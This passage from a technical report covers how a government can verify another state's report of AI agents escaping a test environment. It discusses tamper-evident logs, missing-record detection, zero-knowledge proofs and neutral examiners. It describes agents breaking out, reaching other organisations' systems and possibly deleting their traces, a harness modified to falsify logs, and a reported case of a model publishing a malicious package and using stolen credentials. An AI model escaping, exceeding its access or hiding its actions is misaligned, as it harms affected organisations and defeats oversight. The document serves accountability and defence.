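An administrator with full control of the machine that runs the log can rewrite all of it by changing a record, recomputing every later hash and signing the result with the real key. Zhang acknowledges that such a person could rebuild the whole tree and says the design does not protect against this attack. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, also concedes that a full rewrite is detectable only if someone outside holds the latest hash. The rewritten log passes every internal check and fails only when compared with an old anchor. State B should therefore ask for a proof that any new root is consistent with the root it already holds before accepting it. Splitting the signing key among several people, which Brömme mentions as an option, makes a rewrite harder but does not replace the anchor.

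State A could also show different versions to different recipients. Suppose it also notifies State C, but gives State C a log with the entries about State B removed. Each log is internally consistent, so each government's check succeeds. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, chains and trees caught none of the ten forked logs like these, but comparison with the anchored roots caught them all. Laurie and colleagues warn of the same weakness in certificate logs but leave the remedy to others.

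Recipients can guard against this by comparing anchors over a channel that State A does not run. If State B and State C hold different roots for the same number of records, State A has sealed two versions, and its signature on both makes this hard to deny. If State C's log is longer, the two governments should ask for a consistency proof between the roots. Different roots may have an innocent explanation, since a log redacted for State B and one redacted for State C will have different hashes. State A can avoid this confusion by sealing the full set of records once and proving every extract against that root.

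Clock errors are a more ordinary cause of discrepancies. If the developer's server clock was eight minutes fast, its log will show 02:18 for a connection that one of State B's systems recorded at 02:10. A constant gap across many matching entries points to a clock error, while a gap that varies erratically needs another explanation. A record dated 11:30 in a set that the authority timestamped at 10:04 also indicates a clock error, or a forgery. When preserving the records, the developer should compare each machine's clock with a trusted source and write down the difference. It should not correct the times in the records, because that would change the hashes.

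A counter in each record is better than a clock for establishing the order of events. The order in which anchors reach a blockchain is a poor guide because, as Brömme notes, it may depend on fees and network delays rather than on the order in which the agents acted.

### Agent logs designed in 2026

Several designs published in 2026 apply these mostly old methods to AI agents. The designs differ in what they record.

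| Design | What its designers tested | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Tampering and speed, mostly on synthetic logs; the full system took a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event | Actions that never reach the recorder; the model's reasoning text |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | An edit to one of five records, which the check caught; speed of about 400 actions per second | Attackers with full control of the machine; refused actions |
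| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*) | Three kinds of tampering, all caught; how much of each run it captured | False records signed by a keyholder; the model's internal reasoning |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Mainly whether it blocked forbidden tool calls, across 15 models | Calls that bypass its gateway |
| Black box for agents (Brömme) | Nothing yet; it is a proposal | Whether the captured record is true |

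The edits in these tests were simple and did not change the other hashes, whereas a careful forger would recompute those hashes. None of the tests involved an outside investigator working on a real incident. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric's evidence files so that a third party could check them with ordinary software, but no independent verifier has tried yet.

Some of the omissions would hurt an investigation. When Zhang had an agent attempt five forbidden actions, PunkGo refused them all and logged none. Zhang calls this a deliberate trade-off and suggests logging refusals as an option. State B would want that option, because failed attempts to get out could show when the agents began trying. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning text because it varies between models and raises privacy problems, and because providers may forbid logging it. Investigators would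 then have to get it from the developer's ordinary logs, if those still exist.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It protects the events that reach it, but if an event inside a batch never reaches it, the log does not show that anything is missing. They suggest running the recorder's gateway in sealed hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this.

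Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric recorded every model call the tests expected, but across ten scenarios it captured on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each run should have produced. In Kodathala's trials with two agent systems whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would have no entry for such an action, and all its hashes would still match.

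## Checking whether records are missing

If all 10,000 of the developer's records match the hash that State B has held since 6 March, State B knows that nobody has changed the set since that morning. It still doesn't know whether an agent spent an hour inside a hospital's server on 4 March without leaving an entry, which could matter more than anything in the log.

Zhao proves that a checker who reads only the developer's records cannot reach the verdict "supported" (Corollary 1). This remains true with any kind of seal on the records, including signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outsider (Corollary 3).

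Like the proof of Corollary 1, this proof compares two histories, in this case one with the hospital visit and one without it. If the developer's software wrote no entry for the visit, the developer signs the same 10,000 records in both histories. The records' hash is then also the same, so State B holds the same anchor, and every check succeeds whether the claim is true or false.

The argument no longer applies once State B reads a record that the visit would have changed, such as the hospital's own access log. Every check for missing records works by finding something that the omission would have disturbed and that whoever left out the record could not fix.

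### An experiment with 28 falsified logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao cites, tested the same point on working software. An AI agent runs inside a *harness*, a program that passes messages to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then modified the harness to falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

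A separate program outside the harness kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this ledger with the log. Text found only in the ledger suggested an omission, and text found only in the log suggested a fabrication. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods and produced no false alarms on 28 unaltered aider logs.

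The hash chain could not have done better, because the harness computed the chain from whatever records it wrote. The 28 runs therefore illustrate Zhao's proof but do not measure how often real logs are incomplete. The runs were also an easy test for the ledger, because the researchers knew what they had falsified.

In harder tests, the researchers altered finished logs in one place each and checked every log on its own, as an auditor would. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. None of the 84 unaltered logs set off the check for fabrications. An earlier test on five log formats found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one only after the researchers read the logs and added exemptions.

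The ledger also revealed unintended omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs in one set, though the logs looked complete and orderly.

Reading such logs closely cannot replace a second record. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether each aider log was a faithful account of its run, and neither could tell logs with a missing reply from honest ones. One model labeled 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest logs. The other labeled 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest logs.

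State A's developer probably has no such ledger. Dai and colleagues had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company also found none.

Even if the developer had a ledger, State B would have to ask who ran it, because the experiment assumes an honest operator and in an incident the operator is usually the reporter. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger byte for byte. But State A's developer may also be the model provider, in which case there would be no separate copy. The researchers also confined those runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. State A's agents got out of their network, and a ledger at its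 edge would not have recorded what they did on other people's machines.

### Gaps, regular entries and totals

Even without a second record of every event, State B can look for signs that entries are missing. The simplest sign is a gap in the numbering. If the developer's recorder numbered its entries from 1 and the highest number is 10,212, then 212 numbers do not appear among the 10,000 entries. Some databases skip a number when a write fails, so a gap may not mean that an entry is missing.

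The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues numbers each event and extends the idea to whole batches. The value they publish for batch *t* is

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1))

where M(t) is the Merkle root of the batch, R(t − 1) is the value published for the previous batch, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing them. If somebody deletes an entire batch, the next value refers to one that no surviving batch can produce.

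Numbering shows when someone has removed an entry after the recorder numbered it, but it doesn't show when an event never reached the recorder. Someone who controls the log before its first anchor can also delete an entry and renumber the rest.

Regular entries show when a recorder stopped. A program that writes a status line every minute produces 4,320 lines from the start of 3 March to the end of 5 March. If State B counts only 4,140, three hours are missing, and the times of the surviving lines show which three. The check can detect a gap left when the recorder crashed, an administrator switched it off or an intruder deleted a block of the log. It misses a single deleted entry and any actions the recorder was never set up to log, because the status lines continue as normal.

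A total can reveal omissions even when every line of the log looks right. Suppose each of the forty agents ran on its own rented machine for the full 36 hours. The cloud company's bill should then show 40 × 36 = 1,440 machine-hours. If it shows 1,584, the extra 144 hours would be enough for four more agents. Idle machines could also explain the difference, so State B should ask the developer to account for the extra hours.

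The internet provider's count of outgoing data works the same way. Totals are good for detecting large omissions, such as a whole agent or a large file transfer, but they do not identify the missing event. A login to the hospital's server might use only a few kilobytes, too little to notice in the day's ordinary traffic. The total must also come from someone other than the developer, because a developer that owns its machines and reads its own meters can adjust both the log and the total.

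### Capturing records outside the system

A device on the network cable can record traffic whether or not the AI system logs it. But the traffic contains customers' data and trade secrets, which the developer will not want to give to a foreign government. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, proposes a way around this problem. The proposal is meant for an arms-control agreement between rival states, but it would also help investigate incidents.

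The proposal puts *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, on the link between the AI servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes small groups of data packets without interpreting them and sends only the hashes to the other government. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic. Later, the other government picks some hashes, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed computing environment inside its own data centre. This environment reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose. The owner fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a hash.

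The tap hashes everything that crosses the link, so the owner cannot leave out traffic it wants to hide. If somebody turns the tap off, the other government notices that the hashes have stopped. If the developer's outgoing link had been tapped in March, State B would hold hashes for a visit to the hospital's server even if the developer's software had logged nothing. State B could not tell from the hashes alone that the traffic involved a hospital, so it would have to ask for the right period.

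A tap cannot record traffic on other cables or between machines inside the monitored area, so Cankaya's plan relies on guards, cameras and inspections to rule out hidden links. Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. But the whole system exists only as a draft. Cankaya's open questions include how to install and power the taps securely and how to tell cheating from a technical fault.

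### Estimating the total from two lists

In the constructed case, State B asks the developer and the owners of the three systems to list every contact, meaning every session between an agent and one of those systems. The developer lists 180 and the owners list 60. State B matches the times and addresses and finds 54 contacts on both lists.

Six contacts are therefore on the owners' list alone. These are specific omissions, and State B can ask the developer about each one. The overlap also allows an estimate of how many contacts are on neither list. Statisticians call the method *capture-recapture*, and biologists use it to count animals. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, derive the usual formula, which multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

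180 × 60 / 54 = 200

The owners' list can be used to check the developer's. The developer had 54 of the 60 contacts the owners found, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all contacts, its list of 180 implies a total of 200.

| | On the owners' list | Not on the owners' list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's list | 54 | 126 | 180 |
| Not on the developer's list | 6 | about 14 | about 20 |
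| Total | 60 | about 140 | about 200 |

The two lists together contain 186 different contacts, which leaves about 14 on neither. This estimate has a standard error of about 7 from chance alone, so a true number of 5 or 25 would not be surprising.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the method. Nothing may join or leave the population during the count, which is easy to satisfy for events that are over. Whoever compares the lists must match the entries correctly. Every case must have the same chance of being recorded. The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other.

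Independence is the hardest of these to ensure. Suppose the owners first found only 24 contacts on their own, 18 of which the developer also had. After receiving the developer's list, they searched their logs for its entries and found 36 more. Their list now has 60 contacts and shares 54 with the developer's, as before. But the 24 they found without help give an estimate of 180 × 24 / 18 = 240, which would leave 54 contacts on neither list, almost four times as many.

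The lists can depend on each other even if neither side copied from the other. Both the developer's software and the owners' may miss very short connections, or the agents may have deleted their traces at both ends. The remaining connections then tend to appear on both lists, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If neither side could record a certain type of contact at all, the estimate leaves out every contact of that type.

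Lum and Ball examined a real example of this problem. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011, including 2,103 who were on neither list. But 26 of the 50 states had relied entirely on the media to find cases for one of the lists, and killings that attract media attention are probably more likely to be on the other list. Lum and Ball measured how strongly such lists depended on each other in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists. When they applied those values to the US figures, they estimated about 10,000 killings, nearly half of them on neither list.

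State B can make a rougher version of this correction by multiplying the 14 by an *odds ratio*. This is the odds that a contact on the developer's list is also on the owners' list, divided by the same odds for a contact that the developer missed. If the lists are independent, the ratio is 1. A ratio of 2 would mean 28 unlisted contacts, and 4 would mean 56. State B has no collection of similar incidents from which to choose the ratio, so it should report the range.

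Two lists are not enough to check whether they depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares registers of deaths at work, cites a warning that nobody can test the assumption of independence directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* says that checking for dependence always requires at least one more source. The internet provider's connection records could serve as State B's third list.

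Matching errors usually push the estimate in the other direction. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, studied medical lists on which wrong or mistyped details hide true matches. A badly set clock could also hide matches here. If State B failed to recognise 9 of the 54 shared contacts, the formula would give 180 × 60 / 45 = 240 contacts, 40 more than actually exist.

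A reporter can also manipulate the estimate. If the developer sees the owners' list first, it can add the six contacts it lacked. The overlap is then 60 out of 60, and the estimated number of missing contacts falls to zero. State B should therefore collect both lists, or at least a hash of each, before showing either side the other's list. The estimate also covers only the three named systems. The hospital's owner has contributed no list, so the calculation cannot reveal contacts with the hospital.

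### Why the records are missing

When State B finds a gap, it needs to know how the gap arose, because an innocent gap and a suspicious one support different conclusions.

The developer may never have recorded the events. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes asking companies for logs after employees had used AI tools without approval. Some companies replied three days later that they could not find the logs or had never stored them. Some had wrongly believed they were logging certain events.

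State B can test this explanation by asking for the logging configuration and a sample of records from February. If the same type of entry is missing there too, the gap is probably unrelated to the incident and is not evidence of what the agents did. But the developer can then no longer cite its logs as evidence that there was no other contact, because the logs could not have recorded it.

Expired records leave a different pattern, in which everything older than a certain age is gone, whatever it contained, and the cut-off matches a written policy that predates the incident. The retention period can be very short. Wityak expects firewall records of outgoing connections to AI services to disappear first, though they are often the clearest evidence of what data left a company. Cankaya notes that a US rule, which the government withdrew in May 2026, required federal civilian agencies at the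 highest logging level to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours. An organisation that kept its traffic for exactly that long and discovered State A's incident at 10:04 on 6 March would already have lost all traffic from before 10:04 on 3 March.

The expiry date also matters. If the records expired on 5 March, before anyone knew of the incident, State B can infer only that the evidence is gone. If they expired on 20 March, the developer had two weeks to turn off automatic deletion and didn't. That is a failure to preserve evidence, though carelessness explains it as well as intent does.

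Zhao treats lost records similarly. In the worked case about emails, a firm's authorisation server loses an hour of its log when the firm moves its storage. One email from that hour has no approval in the surviving records, but the approval may have existed, so Zhao's verdict on it is "undecidable". The auditor reports the lost hour separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

Deliberate omission tends to be selective. The gap covers the events in dispute, the entries on either side survive, and an outside record shows that something happened in between. But a selective gap does not prove intent. SWE-agent dropped the replies it had refused, and nobody meant to hide them. An intruder or the agents themselves may also have deleted entries. Before it accuses the developer, State B needs further evidence, such as a deletion command from an employee's account or an earlier copy of the log that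 still contains the entries. Even with such evidence, State B may not know what the missing entries contained, but it should stop relying on the developer's word for any other claim of absence.

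## Testing records that can be shown only in part

State B has held a hash of the developer's 10,000 records since 6 March but has not read any of them. They contain customers' prompts, stolen passwords and details of the developer's network, so State A will not hand over the full set. State B can ask to see some of the records, or parts of them. It can also learn about records it never sees through a cryptographic proof, a sealed computer or a person both governments accept.

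### Opening records at random

The simplest test is a spot check:

1. The developer commits to the whole set and states how many records it contains.
2. State B picks 300 record numbers at random.
3. The developer hands over those 300 records, each with its inclusion proof.
4. State B checks every proof against the root it already holds, then compares the contents with another source.

State B learns the contents of 3% of the log. It chose those records itself, so it doesn't have to trust the developer to choose typical ones.

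If a share p of the records is false, one random pick misses them with probability 1 − p, and n picks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 of 10,000 records are false, opening 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300). If only five are false, the chance is about 14%.

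| False records among 10,000 | Chance that 300 openings find at least one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 20 | 45% | about 1,400 |
| 5 | 14% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The formula allows the same record to be picked twice, which State B would avoid. This hardly matters for 300 openings but does a lot for thousands, so the last column accounts for it.

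Spot checks are good at exposing a log falsified wholesale, but they can easily miss a single hidden event. An hour of access to a hospital's server might leave only five log entries. If the developer rewrote those five before sealing the log, a spot check of 300 entries would have about an 86% chance of missing all of them.

State B must select its records after the commitment. If it named its 300 records first, the developer could leave those accurate and falsify any of the other 9,700. State A may worry that State B will pick records for their secrets and call the choice random. To prevent this, each government can deposit the hash of a secret number. Both then reveal their numbers, and a program derives the selection from them.

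Cankaya's proposal for monitoring data centres relies on random sampling because a cheater has to evade every check to stay hidden. If each check has a 14% chance of detecting the cheating, ten independent checks have about a 78% chance of detecting it at least once. Repeated checks help in continuous monitoring but not with a single incident like State A's.

A mismatched hash may have an innocent cause, so the agreement will soon collapse if the recipient treats every bug as a violation. But the check deters nobody if the reporter can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

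State B still needs to check the opened records against other evidence, because a record that was already false on 6 March will also match the root. It can compare an entry for a login to one of its three systems with that system's own log, but it may have nothing to compare with an entry about a machine inside the developer's network. If it can check only 60 of the 300 records it draws, its chance of catching at least one of 100 false records falls from 95% to about 45%. The draw also cannot include records that were never in the set.

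### Redaction that leaves the hash checkable

An ordinary redacted copy would no longer match State B's anchor. The log design by Bindschaedler and colleagues avoids this by splitting each entry in two. The sensitive contents, or *payload*, go into encrypted storage. A short record stays in the log and contains the event's number and time, the tool's name and a hash of the payload. The hash chain and the Merkle tree cover only these short records.

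State A can therefore give State B all 10,000 short records, and State B can check each one against the root without reading any payloads. If State B later needs the contents of record 4,000, the developer releases the key to that payload. State B then decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the short record.

The software derives a separate key for each payload from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. An auditor with the keys to three events in a thousand cannot work out the other keys, but anyone who obtains a batch key can open every event in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for cooperative audits, and not when a court compels the operator to hand over a batch key. The scheme also depends on the developer keeping the payloads. If the developer deletes one, State B can never read it and has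 only its hash.

The same approach works for parts of a record. The developer hashes the time, the address and the prompt separately, and can then reveal the first two while withholding the third. But a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. The older, still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. The developer should therefore add a separate long random number to each field before hashing it, and reveal each number only with its field.

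Splitting a log this way takes little work, and State A's developer could have done it to its exported log on the morning of 6 March, before sealing it. The method cannot stop the developer from choosing what to withhold. Suppose the developer opens forty entries in which the proxy blocked an agent and withholds the forty-first, in which the agent got through. Every hash would match, and State B would get the impression that the proxy worked.

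The short records give State B some protection. It can count the withheld payloads by hour and by tool. If 500 of 600 redactions fall within two hours on 4 March, State B knows to ask about those hours. It can also demand a reason for each redaction before revealing what its own logs contain, so that the developer cannot tailor the redactions to them.

State B can also make random opening far more effective by using the times and tool names to narrow the set it draws from. Suppose the five false records are among 400 entries for outgoing connections that night. If State B draws its 300 openings from those 400, its chance of finding at least one false record rises from 14% to 99.9%. But the developer's software also wrote the times, and somebody could have changed a false entry's time to another night before the log was sealed.

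### Zero-knowledge proofs

Some claims concern every record in the log. State A might want to show that no committed record names an address outside an agreed list. The list would contain the three systems in State B and the developer's ordinary contacts, such as its software suppliers. Opening every record would settle this but expose the whole log.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer runs a program on the hidden records and produces a short file. State B checks the file with a second program, using only the statement, the list and the commitment. State B learns only that every address in the log is on the list. It has to trust the mathematics and the software, but it doesn't have to trust the developer to run the check honestly.

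A *lookup check* tests statements of this kind. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VerfGraph*, describe one as part of a system for querying private databases. To see how it works, give each address a number. Let the agreed list contain only the three systems, numbered 1, 2 and 5, and let a tiny log of three records name 1, 2 and 1. The developer counts how often each listed address occurs, which is twice, once and never. The software then picks a random number β and compares two sums:

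sum over the log of 1 / (β + address) = sum over the list of count / (β + address)

With β = 1, the log gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 4/3, and the list gives the same total, 2/2 + 1/3 + 0/6 = 4/3.

Now let the hospital be number 3, and let the log list addresses 1, 3 and 3. A developer who knew that β would be 1 could falsely claim three visits to address 2, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 and 3/3 both equal 1. With β = 2, the sums are 11/15 and 3/4, so the false claim fails. The developer therefore has to fix the log and the counts before β is drawn, just as it has to seal its records before State B chooses which to open. Real systems draw β from an enormous range, which makes the chance of a false claim passing negligible. They usually derive β from a hash of the committed data so that the developer cannot choose it.

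State B never sees the addresses, the counts or the sums. Further cryptography lets it verify that the hidden numbers come from the committed log and that the two sums agree.

The time needed to produce and check a proof depends heavily on how designers build it. Ma and colleagues tested nine kinds of database query on tables of 60,000 to 240,000 rows. Producing a proof took between 0.3 and 10 seconds on a server with 24 virtual processors, and checking it took less than 0.03 seconds. Their queries were about social networks, not incident logs, but a log of 10,000 records is much smaller than their tables.

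An, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware*, worked with data closer to State A's. They simulated four routers that committed to their traffic records every five seconds, and they proved that the answers to queries about the combined records were correct. For 3,000 records, the software took about 87 minutes to prove that it had combined them correctly and another 16 minutes to prove the answer to a query, while checking took 3 thousandths of a second.

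Much of the difference comes from the method. An and colleagues used a general-purpose system that can prove the result of almost any program, and it spent most of its time on Merkle trees. They expect a specialised system to be far faster. Ma and colleagues built specialised proofs, but these need a commitment in a particular mathematical form rather than an ordinary hash of a file. State A's developer could have made both the hash and the special commitment on 6 March, since the commitment took at most 0.6 seconds in the tests. If the developer makes the special commitment only in June, State B will also need proof that it covers the same records as the hash.

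Proving a statement about a single number takes even less computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) proved that a client's order of $7.35 million was below a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. The software shows that both the amount and the limit minus the amount are zero or more. If the order were too large, the difference would be negative and no valid proof would exist. A proof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds and 608 bytes. State A could use the same method to show that the traffic leaving the developer's building was too small to include a full copy of the weights, without revealing the exact total.

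Proofs about what a model computed take much longer to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) takes close to 15 minutes. They also cite a company's claim to have proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) per second, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed. Until someone confirms such speeds, proofs are better suited to State A's logs than to its agents' weeks of activity.

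Proofs can also go to an auditor. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, designed a system that lets an independent auditor check the format and general type of agents' messages, and how much text the agents processed, without reading the messages. Verification added less than 4.14% communication overhead. Such an audit could help State B confirm how much the agents did, but it would not show whether a message contained an attack. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, likewise treat proofs as evidence for an auditor's decision on compliance, and consider them best suited to on-demand audits.

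These proofs cover only the data that the developer committed to. Gopalakrishna identifies the gap between the committed value and the original record as the main limitation of such proofs, ahead of their cost. An and colleagues assume that the routers recorded the traffic faithfully. If the developer's log has no entry for the hospital, the proof that every address in the log is on the list still succeeds, because that statement is true of the log.

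The wording can leave further gaps. A proof about the address field does not cover an address an agent typed inside a command. A list with thousands of permitted addresses may include the hospital's. State B therefore has to read the list and the definition of each field as carefully as it would read the records.

Some claims depend on an outside source's judgement as well as the log. For example, State B might ask whether an expert would regard each of the agents' sessions as a break-in. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can check such claims in zero knowledge, even if the checker has plenty of time. The checker must question the outside source, and a question about a hidden record can reveal the record. Their proof uses an idealised source that gives random answers, so particular claims may still be checkable.

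The obstacle disappears if the source signs its answers. The owners of the three systems could sign their log entries and give them to the developer. The developer could then prove to State B that each contact in its own log has a signed counterpart, without showing the contacts. But State B would have to trust the owners to sign only genuine entries, and Chiesa and colleagues note that the signer sees every question.

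### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's own administrator cannot read. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an *attestation*, tells a distant party which program ran. State B could use it as follows:

1. Both governments read a short query program and agree on its hash.
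2. State B sends a fresh random number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The developer loads the log into the sealed area. The program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from State B's.
4. The program answers the query, and the processor signs the answer together with the program's hash and the random number.
5. State B checks the signature.

As with a zero-knowledge proof, State B learns only the answer, but the hardware works at nearly normal speed and the query can be any ordinary program. The query could search the text of every command for hospital names, which would be difficult to express as a few sums. It could also compare the log with a secret list from State B without either government seeing the other's data.

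To get this speed, State B has to trust the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, cautions that users must trust the designer, the manufacturer and their handling of the keys, and that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is typically limited. The developer has physical access to its own machines, so State B would be safer with a machine held by someone other than the developer.

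Even that may not be enough between rival governments. Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or their own. Under the proposal, separate devices repeat the same calculation and the results are compared, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Cankaya prefers to examine samples this way, in a room without network connections, until zero-knowledge proofs mature.

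An attestation identifies the program but not the source of its data. Gopalakrishna warns that a program in the sealed area may have to fetch its data through a computer that the other side controls. Recomputing the root in step 3 partly solves this problem. It confirms that the program received the log sealed on 6 March, but not that the log was complete or true. Gopalakrishna also designed a way to bind an attestation to a zero-knowledge proof so that nobody can combine a genuine attestation with somebody else's proof, but tested it only with a mock authority in place of real hardware.

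State A has to consider how many questions it allows, because fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than 16,000 possibilities, enough to single out one record among 10,000. The same applies to zero-knowledge proofs, which hide everything except the answers. The governments should therefore agree on the number of questions as well as their wording.

### Examination by a neutral party

State A can also let a human examiner read the records. Both governments choose the examiner, whom neither controls, and agree on which records to examine, which questions to answer and what form the answers will take. The examiner checks the records against the root, reads them at the developer's premises and sends State B only the answers in the agreed form. METR and Redwood Research, for example, published outside reports on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

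An examiner can follow a lead that nobody anticipated when writing the questions. If an agent's log mentions a password from a fourth system, the examiner can stop and look for it, whereas the query program would keep counting addresses. An examiner can also judge things that Gopalakrishna acknowledges do not reduce to arithmetic, such as whether an engineer's explanation of the proxy settings is plausible.

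State B must trust the examiner's competence and independence, and State A must trust the examiner with the whole log, which State A's secrecy laws may forbid. Technology can reduce what the examiner has to see. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined told the workshop about audits in which the developer does not reveal its model and the auditor does not reveal its tests.

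The scope of the agreement is the first limit on what the examiner can report. If it covers only 3 to 5 March, an attempt to leave the test environment on 1 March falls outside it, and "no earlier attempts found" would not be evidence that there were none. The agreement should at least let the examiner say that relevant material lies outside the scope, even if the examiner cannot describe it.

Time also limits how many records an examiner can check. At two minutes a record, one examiner would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read all 10,000. The examiner could read 1,200 in five eight-hour days. If five of the 10,000 records were false, a random selection of 1,200 would include at least one of them about 47% of the time, and the examiner would still have to recognise that it was false. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators of AI companies often have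 few resources and limited visibility into how the companies develop their models.

If State A may delete findings before publication, State B cannot tell a clean result from a censored one, even if the examination was thorough. One solution is to require the examiner to answer each question on a fixed list with "yes", "no", "could not determine" or "not permitted to answer". State A can still withhold an answer, but State B will know which question it blocked. The examiner should also be free to list any records they requested but did not receive.

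### Matching the methods to the notification

Each claim in the constructed notification needs its own method, and several depend on evidence from outside the developer.

| Claim | Suitable method | What State B could learn | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents left the test environment between 3 and 5 March | Random opening of connection records, compared with arrivals in State B | Whether the sampled times agree | That nobody left earlier without a record |
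| The agents were the developer's | An examiner or attested program reruns sampled prompts on the sealed weights | Whether those weights reproduce the logged text, allowing for random variation | That no other model took part |
| Forty agents took part | A zero-knowledge count of the agent identifiers in the log | Whether the sealed records name exactly forty | That the log includes every agent |
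| They reached three systems in State B | Redacted records of every contact, with times and addresses open | Which contacts the developer recorded, and how they compare with the owners' logs | What the agents did there, if the payloads stay closed |
| No other system was reached | A zero-knowledge proof that every address is on the agreed list | That no address field in the log names another system | That the agents made no unrecorded or indirect visits |
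| No model weights left | A zero-knowledge proof that the internet provider's signed traffic total is below a limit | That no full copy left over that connection | That nothing left by another route or in part |
| The cause was a misconfigured package proxy | A neutral examiner reads the settings and questions the engineers | A reasoned opinion | That a correct setting would have stopped the agents |
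| The agents were stopped within 36 hours | An attested query for the first and last recorded agent actions | The length of the recorded activity | That no agent continued on somebody else's machine |
| The developer has preserved 10,000 log records | Random opening of 300 records | Whether it can still produce those 300 | That none of the other 9,700 is lost |

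## Comparing a report with evidence its author does not control

All the methods in the previous section examine records that the developer chose to keep. To learn about events missing from those records, State B needs *independent records*, made and kept by someone other than the developer and its agents.

### Finding independent records

An agent that gets onto the internet uses other people's machines at every step, and the owners of those machines often keep logs for billing or security. A recipient of the report can follow the agent's path and list those owners.

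Several outside parties may have records of the malicious package described in Anthropic's July report. During a test that should have had no internet access, Claude Mythos 5 published the package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic, the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account and found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed public for about an hour, until PyPI's security systems removed it. Fifteen systems ran it, including a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company. The email provider, PyPI, the owners of the fifteen systems and the security company may all have records that Anthropic did not write.

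State B can start from the developer's internet addresses and ask its own hospitals, universities and internet providers to search for them. It should ask for every connection from those addresses between 1 and 8 March, rather than whether somebody logged in at 02:10 on 4 March, because organisations that are asked about one login may not look for anything else.

| Who keeps the record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
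|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | When somebody connected, from which address, with which account, and what they opened or changed | Whether a person or an agent used the account |
| Internet provider | When two addresses were in contact and how much data passed between them | The content, if the connection was encrypted |
| Cloud company | Which customer rented a machine and when it ran | What the customer's software was trying to do |
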